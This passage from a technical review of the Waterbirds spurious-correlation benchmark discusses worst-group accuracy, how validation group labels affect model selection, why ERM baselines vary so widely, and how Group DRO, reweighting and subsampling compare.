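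After training, the evaluator computes the dataset's official scores from the predictions, the true labels and the metadata. For the Waterbirds test pictures, these scores include worst-group accuracy and the adjusted average. Sharing an evaluator removes a common source of error, since two researchers who write their own scoring code can easily weight the groups differently.

The example scripts, which users have to install from source, also have default training settings for each dataset. Meerkat, a Python library for working with datasets, includes a copy of them in its documentation. For Waterbirds they are:

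| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50, pretrained |
| Grouping fields | Background and label |
| Validation metric | Worst-group accuracy |
| Loss | Cross-entropy |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 1.0 |
| Batch size | 128 |
| Epochs | 300 |
| Image preparation | Resize and crop to the centre |

Waterbirds is so small that 300 epochs (passes through the training set) amount to about 1.4 million image views, slightly fewer than in the 12 default epochs on iWildCam.

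The weight decay of 1.0 is more unusual. This penalty keeps a network's weights small and makes it harder for the network to memorize its training data. It is at least a hundred times larger than the values for the other image datasets in the Meerkat copy, which range from 0 to 0.01. A heavy penalty suits Group DRO, which stops being useful once the network fits every training picture and no group has a noticeable loss. But the same penalty also applies to ERM by default. The 2019 network that scored 60.0% had classified every training picture correctly, so an ERM run with these settings should not be expected to reproduce that figure.

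Meerkat's copy comes from a past version of the WILDS code, and the defaults may have changed since, so anyone reporting a Waterbirds result from the package should list the settings instead of writing "default".

### WILDS 2.0 and the state of the project

Version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets, all except RxRx1 and Py150. Depending on the dataset, these data come from the training domains, the validation or test domains, or extra domains that appear nowhere else. For Camelyon17, a method can now use unlabelled tissue images from the test hospital before the final test. This makes the task easier than classical domain generalization, in which the method has no data from the test hospital until then.

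The update did not change the labelled data or the metrics, so scores from before and after it are directly comparable, according to the WILDS home page. A fair comparison still requires noting which methods used the unlabelled data. That data can also be demanding to use because of its size. The unlabelled images for PovertyMap are a 172.7 GB download, compared with 13.1 GB for the labelled ones.

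The team no longer maintains the leaderboard, but the current package, version 2.0.1, still computes all the scores the leaderboard displayed. The leaderboard listed methods that used the standard data and default networks separately from those that used other networks or extra training data. Readers now have to check each paper to see which networks and data a method used, and how many runs its scores are based on. The team normally averages three runs, but uses ten for Camelyon17 because its results vary so much with the random seed, and advises on the WILDS package page against developing a method on that dataset alone.

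The team has also moved its dataset archives from CodaLab to Hugging Face, except for OGB-MolPCBA, which still comes from its original source. The contents and splits are unchanged. Older installations of the package may still try to download from CodaLab, in which case the user has to update the code or download the files manually.

It is unclear whether the Waterbirds archive moved too. The instructions on the WILDS package page don't mention it, although they do mention DomainNet, which is also outside the benchmark. According to the instructions, only the releases in the Hugging Face collection have moved. An existing copy of Waterbirds will still work with the package. Anyone without a copy would do better to look for the released archive, since the 2019 script won't reproduce it exactly.

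## Worst-group accuracy and how models are chosen by it

Papers on Waterbirds usually report two scores for each model, and both come from its accuracy on each of the four groups. Let A₁ to A₄ be the shares of test pictures that the model classifies correctly in each group, and q₁ to q₄ the groups' shares of the training set. Then

worst-group accuracy = min(A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄)

adjusted average accuracy = q₁A₁ + q₂A₂ + q₃A₃ + q₄A₄.

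The table gives both scores and the plain test average for a classifier that uses only the background and for an ERM network whose group accuracies come from *Just Train Twice*.

| | Training share | Background only | ERM network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |
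| Adjusted average | | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Plain test average | | 50.0% | 85.9% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 72.6% |

The adjusted averages are only 2.3 points apart, although the first classifier uses no information about the birds. The plain average separates the two classifiers better, but a classifier that labels every picture "landbird" still scores 77.8% on it, and 0% on the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy for any test set that mixes these four groups, whatever the proportions, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of A₁ to A₄. Sagawa and colleagues use the same argument, in terms of loss, to justify training for the worst group. The bound doesn't apply to images outside these groups, such as birds over a city street.

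Readers should check which average a paper reports. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on improving a network's final layer using the validation pictures that are hardest for it, lists an average of 90.2% for ERM and 93.5% for Group DRO. The Group DRO figure is the adjusted average from 2019. The ERM figure is probably a plain average, since ERM networks usually have adjusted averages of about 97%. The table makes Group DRO's average look higher than ERM's, but it was a few points lower in the 2019 experiments.

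### How precise the scores are

If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p* and the test includes *n* pictures of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy, this is about 1.2 points for the 642 test pictures in each waterbird group and 0.6 points for the 2,255 in each landbird group. In the validation set, which has 133 pictures in each waterbird group, it is 2.6 points.

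In a waterbird group of 642 pictures, a one-point lead is about six pictures. Comparing two models on the same pictures removes some of the noise, because both will get the easy ones right. But if the models label 40 of the pictures differently, for example, the standard error of the difference is still about one point, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

Taking the minimum also pushes the score down. A model that was truly 90% accurate on all four groups would score about 89% on average, because at least one group usually comes out a little low by chance. This penalizes models with nearly equal accuracy across groups, which most of the methods aim for.

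Scores also vary with the random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the training pictures. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, ran each setting five times. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation was 1.0 points for ERM, 3.4 for Group DRO and 0.2 for JTT, the method from *Just Train Twice*. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, got 1.6 for JTT over three seeds. A standard deviation from three or five runs is a rough estimate, so a very small one shouldn't be taken too seriously.

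Averaging over more seeds reduces this variation but not the sampling error, because every run uses the same test pictures. In the 2026 comparison by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, their own method comes first on Waterbirds with 93.1%, ahead of a rival with 93.0%. That gap amounts to less than one picture in a waterbird group. Both scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over three seeds, but this leaves out the sampling error, which is about one point in a waterbird group.

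The same table gives Group DRO as 91.4 ± 1.1. Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 1.1 from the size of the test group, but the table describes it as variation over seeds, which is what "±" means elsewhere in the column.

### Group labels in the validation set

A typical Waterbirds experiment trains a network many times with different hyperparameters, checks it on the validation set after every epoch, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. This requires a background label for each of the 1,199 validation pictures, so a method that trains without group labels can still depend on them for choosing the model. Some papers now mark this dependence in their tables. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) distinguishes methods that use validation group labels only for tuning from those that also use them to set weights or train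 the model.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that tuning on the validation set also gives a method information about the test distribution, because both sets have balanced backgrounds, even if the researcher never looks at the group labels. The background-only classifier has a plain average accuracy of 50% on the Waterbirds validation set, so anyone tuning by that average would reject it. On a validation set split off at random from the training data, it would score about 95%.

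Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning by worst-group accuracy would also be harder and noisier on such a skewed set. With only about 14 waterbirds on land, the standard error at 90% accuracy would be about 8 points instead of 2.6, and the choice of the best of 50 models would depend largely on luck.

### What happens without those labels

*Just Train Twice* tests how much the labels matter by tuning three methods in two ways. All three give more weight to training pictures that a network gets wrong or finds hard, and none uses group labels in training. Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

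| Method | Tuned for worst-group accuracy | Tuned for average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |

The drops in worst-group accuracy range from 14 to 34 points. Without validation group labels, JTT barely improves on the original ERM network's 60.0%. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select longer training and a weaker penalty on the weights, which let the network memorize the minority pictures instead of learning from them.

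Idrissi and colleagues found the same problem in seven methods, including ERM and Group DRO. Averaged over Waterbirds and three other datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points when they selected models by average accuracy. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it, and their results support this. ERM with group labels used only for selection averaged 73.5%, while Group DRO with group labels used only for training averaged 65.6%.

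Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*. They weighted the validation pictures to match the training proportions, so that the balanced backgrounds could not help, and used the weighted average for both tuning and early stopping. Their network was ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

| Method | Adjusted average of chosen model | Worst group of chosen model | Mean worst group over all settings tried |
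|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.7% | 44.9% | 27.2% |
| LfF | 97.5% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| JTT | 97.7% | 44.5% | 49.6% |
| MaskTune | 98.2% | 35.7% | 46.8% |

MaskTune hides the parts of each picture that a first network relied on, then trains further. It had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. For JTT and MaskTune, picking a setting at random would have worked better, on average, than picking the one with the best validation accuracy. Even Group DRO, which used group labels in training, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 68.5%.

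The team also measures the "price of unawareness", the worst-group accuracy of the best setting divided by that of the chosen one. It was 1.36 for JTT, so the best setting reached about 60%, still far below the published 86.7%. The smaller network could be one reason for the gap. Early stopping by average accuracy could be another, since it affected every setting.

Early stopping based on average accuracy fails because of the order in which a network learns. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked a ResNet-34 as it trained on Waterbirds and found that it learned the majority groups first. As it later improved on the minority groups, its accuracy on the majority groups fell for several epochs before recovering. The majority groups dominate the average, so it fell too. A rule that stops training when the average gets worse would stop just as the network was becoming less dependent on the background.

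### Selection rules that need fewer labels, or none

Li and colleagues propose choosing the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. For Waterbirds, this is

|accuracy on waterbirds − accuracy on landbirds|,

which needs no background labels. On Waterbirds it worked about as well as selection by worst-group accuracy: 89.1% against 89.2% for their own method, BAM, and 87.1% against 86.8% for JTT. On CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced, both methods lost about 3 points.

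The rule's weakness is that it gives a perfect score to a classifier that uses only the background, since such a classifier is equally accurate on waterbirds and landbirds. The ERM network in the first table scores nearly as well. With balanced backgrounds, it is right on 84.5% of waterbirds and 86.3% of landbirds, a difference of less than 2 points, although its accuracy differs by up to 27 points between groups. Li and colleagues prove only that small differences between groups imply a small difference between classes, and the converse is false. The rule may be good for deciding when to stop training with a method that already gives extra weight to minority pictures, but I don't expect it to distinguish such a method from ERM.

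*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses inferred groups instead. It splits the validation set into two "environments" using an earlier ERM model's predictions, then splits each environment by label. The researcher picks the model with the highest accuracy on the worst of the four parts. Each part still mixes true groups, so accuracy on the worst part can overstate accuracy on the true worst group. But the ranking of models can still be right if the mixtures differ enough.

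Another option is to label fewer pictures. *Just Train Twice* reports 84.0% for JTT with a fifth of the validation set, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. The rise from a fifth to a tenth is presumably noise. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) use the labelled validation pictures to train the final layer as well as to select models. The accuracy of their method fell only from 90.9% with all the labels to 87.8% with 5% of them.

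These savings are smaller than they look, because the reduced sets still have balanced backgrounds. A tenth of the validation set includes about 13 waterbirds on land. Finding that many in data with the training set's proportions would require labeling about 1,100 pictures.

### Why ERM scores differ so much

ERM is the baseline for nearly every method, yet its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 6.7% to 85.5%.

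| Source | Network | Training and selection | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50 | One epoch | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Standard penalty, trained to convergence | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Small grid, validation worst group | 63.7% |
| *Just Train Twice* | ResNet-50 | Validation worst group | 72.6% |
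| Idrissi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 50 random settings, validation worst group | 85.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Fixed standard settings | 69.8% |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Validation average, training proportions | 44.9% |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | ResNet-50 | No group labels | 74.6% |

The lowest scores come from networks that had not fitted the minority pictures even in training. After one epoch, the 2019 network had an adjusted average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the scores of the background-only classifier.

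The gap between 63.7% and 85.5% is more surprising, because both teams used ResNet-50 and selected models by validation worst-group accuracy. The main difference seems to be the hyperparameter search. Sagawa and colleagues tried three weight penalties, each with one learning rate, and always used batches of 128 images. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size, and their five best ERM settings had an average batch size of 4. Even those five ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, so a shorter search could easily have produced a baseline several points lower.

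The choice of network also affects worst-group accuracy. In the 2026 experiments by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, ERM reached 82.7% with ConvNeXt, a newer image network, and 68.4% with a linear classifier on the features of CLIP, a vision-language model. Roder and Schweighofer, also in 2026, reported 74.9%, which is close to the ResNet-50 result.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training pictures. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which studies how to select useful subsets of training data, reports 52.3% when the subset is chosen at random. Accuracy rose to 63.7% when the subset's group proportions matched those of the paper's own selection, in which 18.8% of the pictures came from minority groups.

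The choice of baseline can determine whether a method appears to work. The JTT paper reports 86.7% for JTT, 14 points above its score for ERM. When Idrissi and colleagues tried the same number of random hyperparameter settings for both methods, JTT scored 85.6% and ERM 85.5%.

Many papers copy their baselines from earlier ones, which makes this harder to notice. The 2025 paper on sample reweighting lists 91.4% for Group DRO and 86.7% for JTT, the same figures as in 2019 and 2021. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (Kim, Lim and Song, 2022) reprints 63.7% for ERM beside its own result of 72.4% for ASAM, a variant of standard training that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. This puts ASAM almost 9 points ahead, but it has no lead over the 72.6% that ERM had already scored in *Just Train Twice*.

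## Training with group labels: Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling

The Waterbirds training set includes a background label for every picture, so researchers can use the groups in training as well as in scoring. Group DRO concentrates training on the groups that currently have the highest loss. Reweighting gives each picture a fixed weight so that all groups count equally, and subsampling discards pictures until the groups are the same size. Each method can bring worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds close to 90%, but Group DRO and reweighting do so only if the network is prevented from fitting its training pictures perfectly.

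### The worst case over mixtures of groups

Let L₁ to L₄ be a network's average losses on the four groups. If the groups have shares q′₁ to q′₄ in the test data, the expected test loss is

q′₁L₁ + q′₂L₂ + q′₃L₃ + q′₄L₄.

ERM minimizes this sum with the training shares in place of the test shares. Group DRO assumes that the test shares are unknown and minimizes the sum for the worst possible choice of them. That sounds like a search over infinitely many mixtures, but the answer is simple. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group has a share of one. The worst case over all mixtures is therefore

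max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄).

Suppose the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 1.2 for landbirds on water, 1.6 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. Weighting each group by its share of the training data gives an ERM loss of about 0.18, while the Group DRO loss is 1.6, the highest of the four. Reducing the loss on waterbirds on land by 0.1 would lower the ERM loss by about 0.001 and the Group DRO loss by 0.1.

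Before group DRO, researchers often used distributionally robust optimization to train models to perform well on all distributions within some distance of the training data. This can improve performance on implausible test data but worsen it on plausible data, so Sagawa and colleagues considered only mixtures of known groups.

The restriction also limits Group DRO's protection to mixtures of the training groups. If the waterbirds on land in the test set belonged to different species from those in training, the test data would no longer be such a mixture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests a moderate shift of this kind. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods, but the paper's own method, which also allows for changes within each group, was much more robust.

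### The algorithm, line by line

The maximum is awkward to optimize directly, because computing it exactly requires the loss on every training picture. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight for each group and update the weights and the network together:

1. Start with a network and a set of group weights that add up to one.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups.
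3. Draw a training picture from that group and compute the network's loss on it.
4. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
5. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
6. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the picture, scaling the adjustment by the group's new weight.
7. Return to step 2.

In practice each step uses a batch of pictures, which can include all four groups. With equal starting weights, the losses from the example above and η = 0.5, one update of all four weights looks like this:

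| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.23 | 0.36 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.18 |

If the losses stayed the same for ten such updates, waterbirds on land would have 88% of the weight, and the weighted loss would be close to the largest group loss. In real training, their weight grows more slowly as the network improves on them, and another group's weight can overtake theirs. The step size is also usually smaller. Idrissi and colleagues, for example, used 0.1.

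An earlier version of the algorithm picked out the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Training with their gradual updates takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They also prove an error bound for convex losses, which have no local minimum worse than the global one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the guarantee does not cover the Waterbirds experiments.

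### Why it fails when the network fits everything

Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss on the *training* data. A ResNet-50 is large enough to classify all 4,795 training pictures correctly, with almost zero loss on each of the four groups. At that point no group has a much higher loss to reduce, and the network is close to optimal for both ERM and Group DRO.

The remaining problem is the generalization gap, the difference between a group's test loss and its training loss. A network can memorize the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning anything that helps it classify new ones. The gap for that group is then large, even though its training loss is zero.

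Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways to keep the network from fitting the data perfectly. One was to raise the penalty on the size of the network's parameters from 0.0001, the standard value, to 1.0. The other was to stop after one epoch. They measured the following accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Setting | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Adjusted average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
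| Standard penalty, 300 epochs | ERM | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| | Group DRO | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| | Group DRO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| One epoch | ERM | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| | Group DRO | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

Regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, helped Group DRO and badly hurt ERM. When a network cannot fit every picture, the ones it gets wrong under ERM are mostly minority pictures, because they barely affect the average loss. Group DRO does not allow lower accuracy in one group in exchange for a better average, so its training accuracy stays high in every group and carries over better to the test set.

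(In the one-epoch run, Group DRO was more accurate on test pictures than on training pictures. The likely reason is that the training figure includes predictions from early in the epoch, when the network had learned very little.)

The top two rows don't quite fit the explanation. Under standard regularization, Group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. They did on CelebA, where both scored 41.1%. Many different networks can fit the training set perfectly, and the two methods presumably arrived at different ones. Group DRO gives minority pictures more weight from the start of training, and some of that effect seems to remain after every loss is close to zero.

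Nguyen and colleagues later saw the same weakness as training progressed. In their experiment, Group DRO's worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds stayed near 100%, but its validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs.

### The default settings and the ERM baseline

The default Waterbirds settings in the WILDS package, as copied by Meerkat, match the strong-penalty setting in the table, so ERM with these defaults should score closer to 21% than 60% on the worst group. The score might be somewhat higher because the defaults also select a model by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

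Using the same settings for every method favours Group DRO on Waterbirds. In the search by Idrissi and colleagues, Group DRO did best with a penalty of 1.0, while ERM did best with a penalty of 0.001 and a learning rate ten times higher. Group DRO's lead over ERM was 63 points under the strong penalty in 2019, 28 points after Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, and less than 2 points in the larger search by Idrissi's team. A paper that reports a large improvement over ERM should therefore show that the penalty and learning rate were tuned separately for ERM.

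Recent papers report ERM scores well above 21%: 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) and 72.6% in *Let Samples Speak* (2025). Some still copy the 2019 Group DRO result, including *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026).

### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by only 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore do not produce equal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding an estimate of the generalization gap to each group's loss, so that the network minimizes the largest value of

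L_g + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training pictures in group *g* and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. The square root comes from statistical theory, in which bounds on the gap typically shrink with the square root of the sample size.

The best value of C on the Waterbirds validation set was 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land, 0.15 for landbirds on water, 0.06 for waterbirds on water and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land, with 56 pictures, must therefore reach a training loss about 0.23 lower than landbirds on land, with 3,498, for their adjusted losses to be equal. At C = 4 the correction was too strong, and the small groups did better while the large ones did worse.

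The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the adjusted average from 96.6% to 93.7%. On data with the training proportions, the error rate would nearly double, from 3.4% to 6.3%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the minority groups will be where the model is used.

Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid when the group proportions stay as they were in training, because the background then helps predict the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in regression models, relying less on a spurious feature can increase the test loss on data like the training data.

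Group DRO also requires group labels, but they can be imperfect. In an experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The lipstick label is closely related to gender, so this result is little evidence of what would happen if the true spurious attribute were missing.

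### Fixed weights instead of moving ones

Reweighting is a simpler way to give small groups more influence on training. It divides the loss on each picture by its group's share of the training set. Drawing the groups with equal probability, as the WILDS group loader does by default, has the same effect on average. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, call the first method upweighting and the second upsampling, but many papers use the terms loosely. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, use "upweighting" for a method that draws the groups with equal probability.

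They compared it with ERM and Group DRO after tuning the penalty and stopping time of each:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Adjusted average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |

Upweighting achieved most of the improvement. The further 3.4 points for Group DRO are about twice the standard error of the difference, so they may be real. But the comparison slightly favored Group DRO, which also had the group-size adjustment, with six values of C to choose from. Without the adjustment or early stopping, Group DRO scored 84.6% under the strong penalty, below the upweighting result, so the adjustment may account for much of the lead.

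Upweighting, which uses fixed weights, scored 64.8% on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, below ERM's 66.4% and far below Group DRO's 77.7%. Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, so weights based only on size can put too much emphasis on a small group that is already easy.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some set of fixed weights matches Group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample showing that such weights may not exist.

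The counterexample has two training examples and a model with a single parameter. Setting A of the parameter suits the first example and setting B suits the second, and each leaves the other example with a loss of 1.0. A compromise setting between them has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO chooses the compromise because it has the lowest worst-case loss. No weighting of the examples can select it. If each example has a loss of zero at the setting that suits it, equal weights give A and B a weighted loss of 0.5, below the compromise's 0.6. Unequal weights make the loss of either A or B even lower, while the compromise stays at 0.6.

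This could not happen with convex losses, because the loss halfway between A and B would be at most 0.5 for both examples. The counterexample proves that Group DRO can find solutions that weighting misses, but not that this is common in real networks. The evidence for such an advantage on Waterbirds is weak.

### How a larger model can undo reweighting

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at why fitting the training data perfectly is harmful. Overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. This usually improves average accuracy, as it did in their experiments.

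The Waterbirds models were reweighted linear classifiers, trained without regularization on 1 to 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed ResNet-18. The best model had 90 features, misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group, and reached a worst-group test accuracy of 73.4%. Among the models large enough to fit every training picture, the best reached 57.6%. On CelebA, where the models were small neural networks of varying width, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% for the narrowest network to below 40% for the widest ones.

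The team's explanation is that training tends to find the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. A classifier that uses the background has to memorize the 240 minority pictures in the Waterbirds training set, while one that uses the bird has to memorize every picture in which the bird is hard to recognize. If those pictures made up 10% of the training set, there would be about 480 of them, and using the background would require less memorization. A small model cannot memorize either set, so it does best by using the bird once the minority pictures have large weights.

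Results from a simulation support this account. Large models stopped doing worse than small ones on the worst group when the majority and minority groups were the same size, or when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise.

On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty keeps adjusting because its loss never reaches exactly zero. It gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Multiplying the losses by positive weights doesn't change that boundary, so reweighted training and ERM produce the same classifier in the limit. A penalty or early stopping keeps training away from this limit, which helps explain why reweighting works with them.

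The 2020 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently overparameterized classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group, while a small reweighted one misclassifies less than a quarter. One assumption is that at most one training example in 2,001 is from a minority group, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. The theorem therefore shows that the failure can happen, but it can't be used to predict a score for Waterbirds.

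### Throwing pictures away

If classifiers use the background because that leaves fewer pictures to memorize, removing pictures from the larger groups should help. Subsampling keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 pictures from each other group, for a total of 224, less than 5% of the Waterbirds training set. The background doesn't match the bird in 112 of these, so a classifier that uses the background has to memorize 112 pictures. If the bird is hard to recognize in 10% of the 224, a classifier that uses the bird has to memorize only about 22.

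In the 2020 experiments, larger models did better on the worst group when they trained on subsampled data, but worse when they trained with reweighting. On Waterbirds, CelebA and simulated data, large models with subsampling matched or beat the best small models with reweighting. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.9% with subsampling and 74.4% with reweighting, while average accuracy was nearly the same.

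Idrissi and colleagues tested the idea with full-size networks and a much larger search for good settings. They also tried balancing only the two classes, which needs no background labels. The last two columns of the table are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The final column shows how much worst-group accuracy fell when they used only a weak penalty and no early stopping.

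| Method | Waterbirds | Four datasets | Drop without strong regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Classes reweighted | 86.1% | 76.2% | 6.5 points |
| Classes subsampled | 82.4% | 69.6% | 8.5 points |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6% | 78.4% | 12.0 points |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

Group subsampling scored highest on Waterbirds, but Idrissi's team found no statistically significant difference between the three methods that use group labels. They did not reproduce the 2019 ranking, in which Group DRO was ahead of reweighting. Group DRO also scored 4 points lower than in 2019. Their search did not include the group-size adjustment, which could explain part of the drop.

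Group DRO's lead across the four datasets comes mostly from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are a useful clue for only a small part of that dataset, so discarding most of the data to remove the correlation does more harm than good. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background is a clue for nearly every picture.

Balancing the classes does little for Waterbirds because it leaves the mix of backgrounds within each class unchanged, so the network can still use the background to predict the class. After class subsampling, 95% of the remaining landbirds are still on land, and only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water are left.

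Group subsampling's practical advantages are greater than its small lead in accuracy. Across the four datasets, a typical epoch took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO. Subsampling also hardly depended on regularization. On Waterbirds, the best network came at about epoch 3 with reweighting, epoch 6 with Group DRO and epoch 175 with subsampling. Subsampling would therefore be safer for someone without a good validation set for deciding when to stop training.

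Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting with early stopping is a little like subsampling. Their best reweighted network for CelebA had trained on only about 44% of the majority examples when it stopped. For Waterbirds, the same calculation gives about 64% of the landbirds on land, whereas subsampling keeps 1.6%, so the resemblance is much weaker.

They also conclude that if a network can do this well with 224 images, either the benchmark task is too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571.

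### What later work confirms and revises

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason why discarding data can help. It proves that balancing the groups in this way lowers the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group contains more of these extremes than a small one, and the max-margin boundary depends on them.

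Later work also supports the warning about long training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports a "catastrophic collapse" in worst-group accuracy when networks train for a long time with reweighted classes on CelebA and CivilComments. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, because the network sees those few examples repeatedly. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the same dependence on stopping time in a simplified model of how a network's features develop.

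The preference for subsampling over reweighting is less secure. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives the best weights for a linear classifier on imbalanced classes. These differ from the weights that would be best with unlimited data, and they produce a much lower error on the worst class. In its simulations, well-chosen weights and subsampling both equalized the errors of the two classes, but the errors were much lower with weighting. Overparameterization still limited how much the weights could correct. The analysis concerns classes in synthetic data, so it doesn't overturn the Waterbirds results, but it suggests that the earlier comparisons may have used poor weights by basing them on inverse group size.

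*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally corrected networks more strongly than last-layer retraining, though training took longer. Both methods had the same number of minority examples, but Group DRO also used the rest of the training set. On one version of an artificial dataset of squares, the network still misclassified about half of the minority examples after Group DRO, and its accuracy on the majority groups had fallen.

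Hill and colleagues provide further evidence that group balance matters more than the training procedure. In their experiments, last-layer retraining did not improve on ERM when its data had the same group proportions as the training set, but improved greatly when the groups were more evenly balanced.

The groups don't have to be balanced exactly. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* estimates which Waterbirds pictures are in the minority groups and uses those estimates to rebalance the data. Its method flags about twice as many pictures as it should, yet worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, and the majority groups lose only one or two points. Giving extra weight to a majority picture by mistake does less harm than missing a minority picture, because there are only 240 minority pictures. The result comes from one run on one dataset.

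## Training without group labels: inferring groups and changing the data

Waterbirds comes with background labels, but in most real datasets someone would have to add such labels by hand, and might not know which attribute to label. Many methods therefore try to do without them. Most start from the observation that a network that relies on the background makes many of its mistakes on minority pictures, so its mistakes can stand in for group labels.

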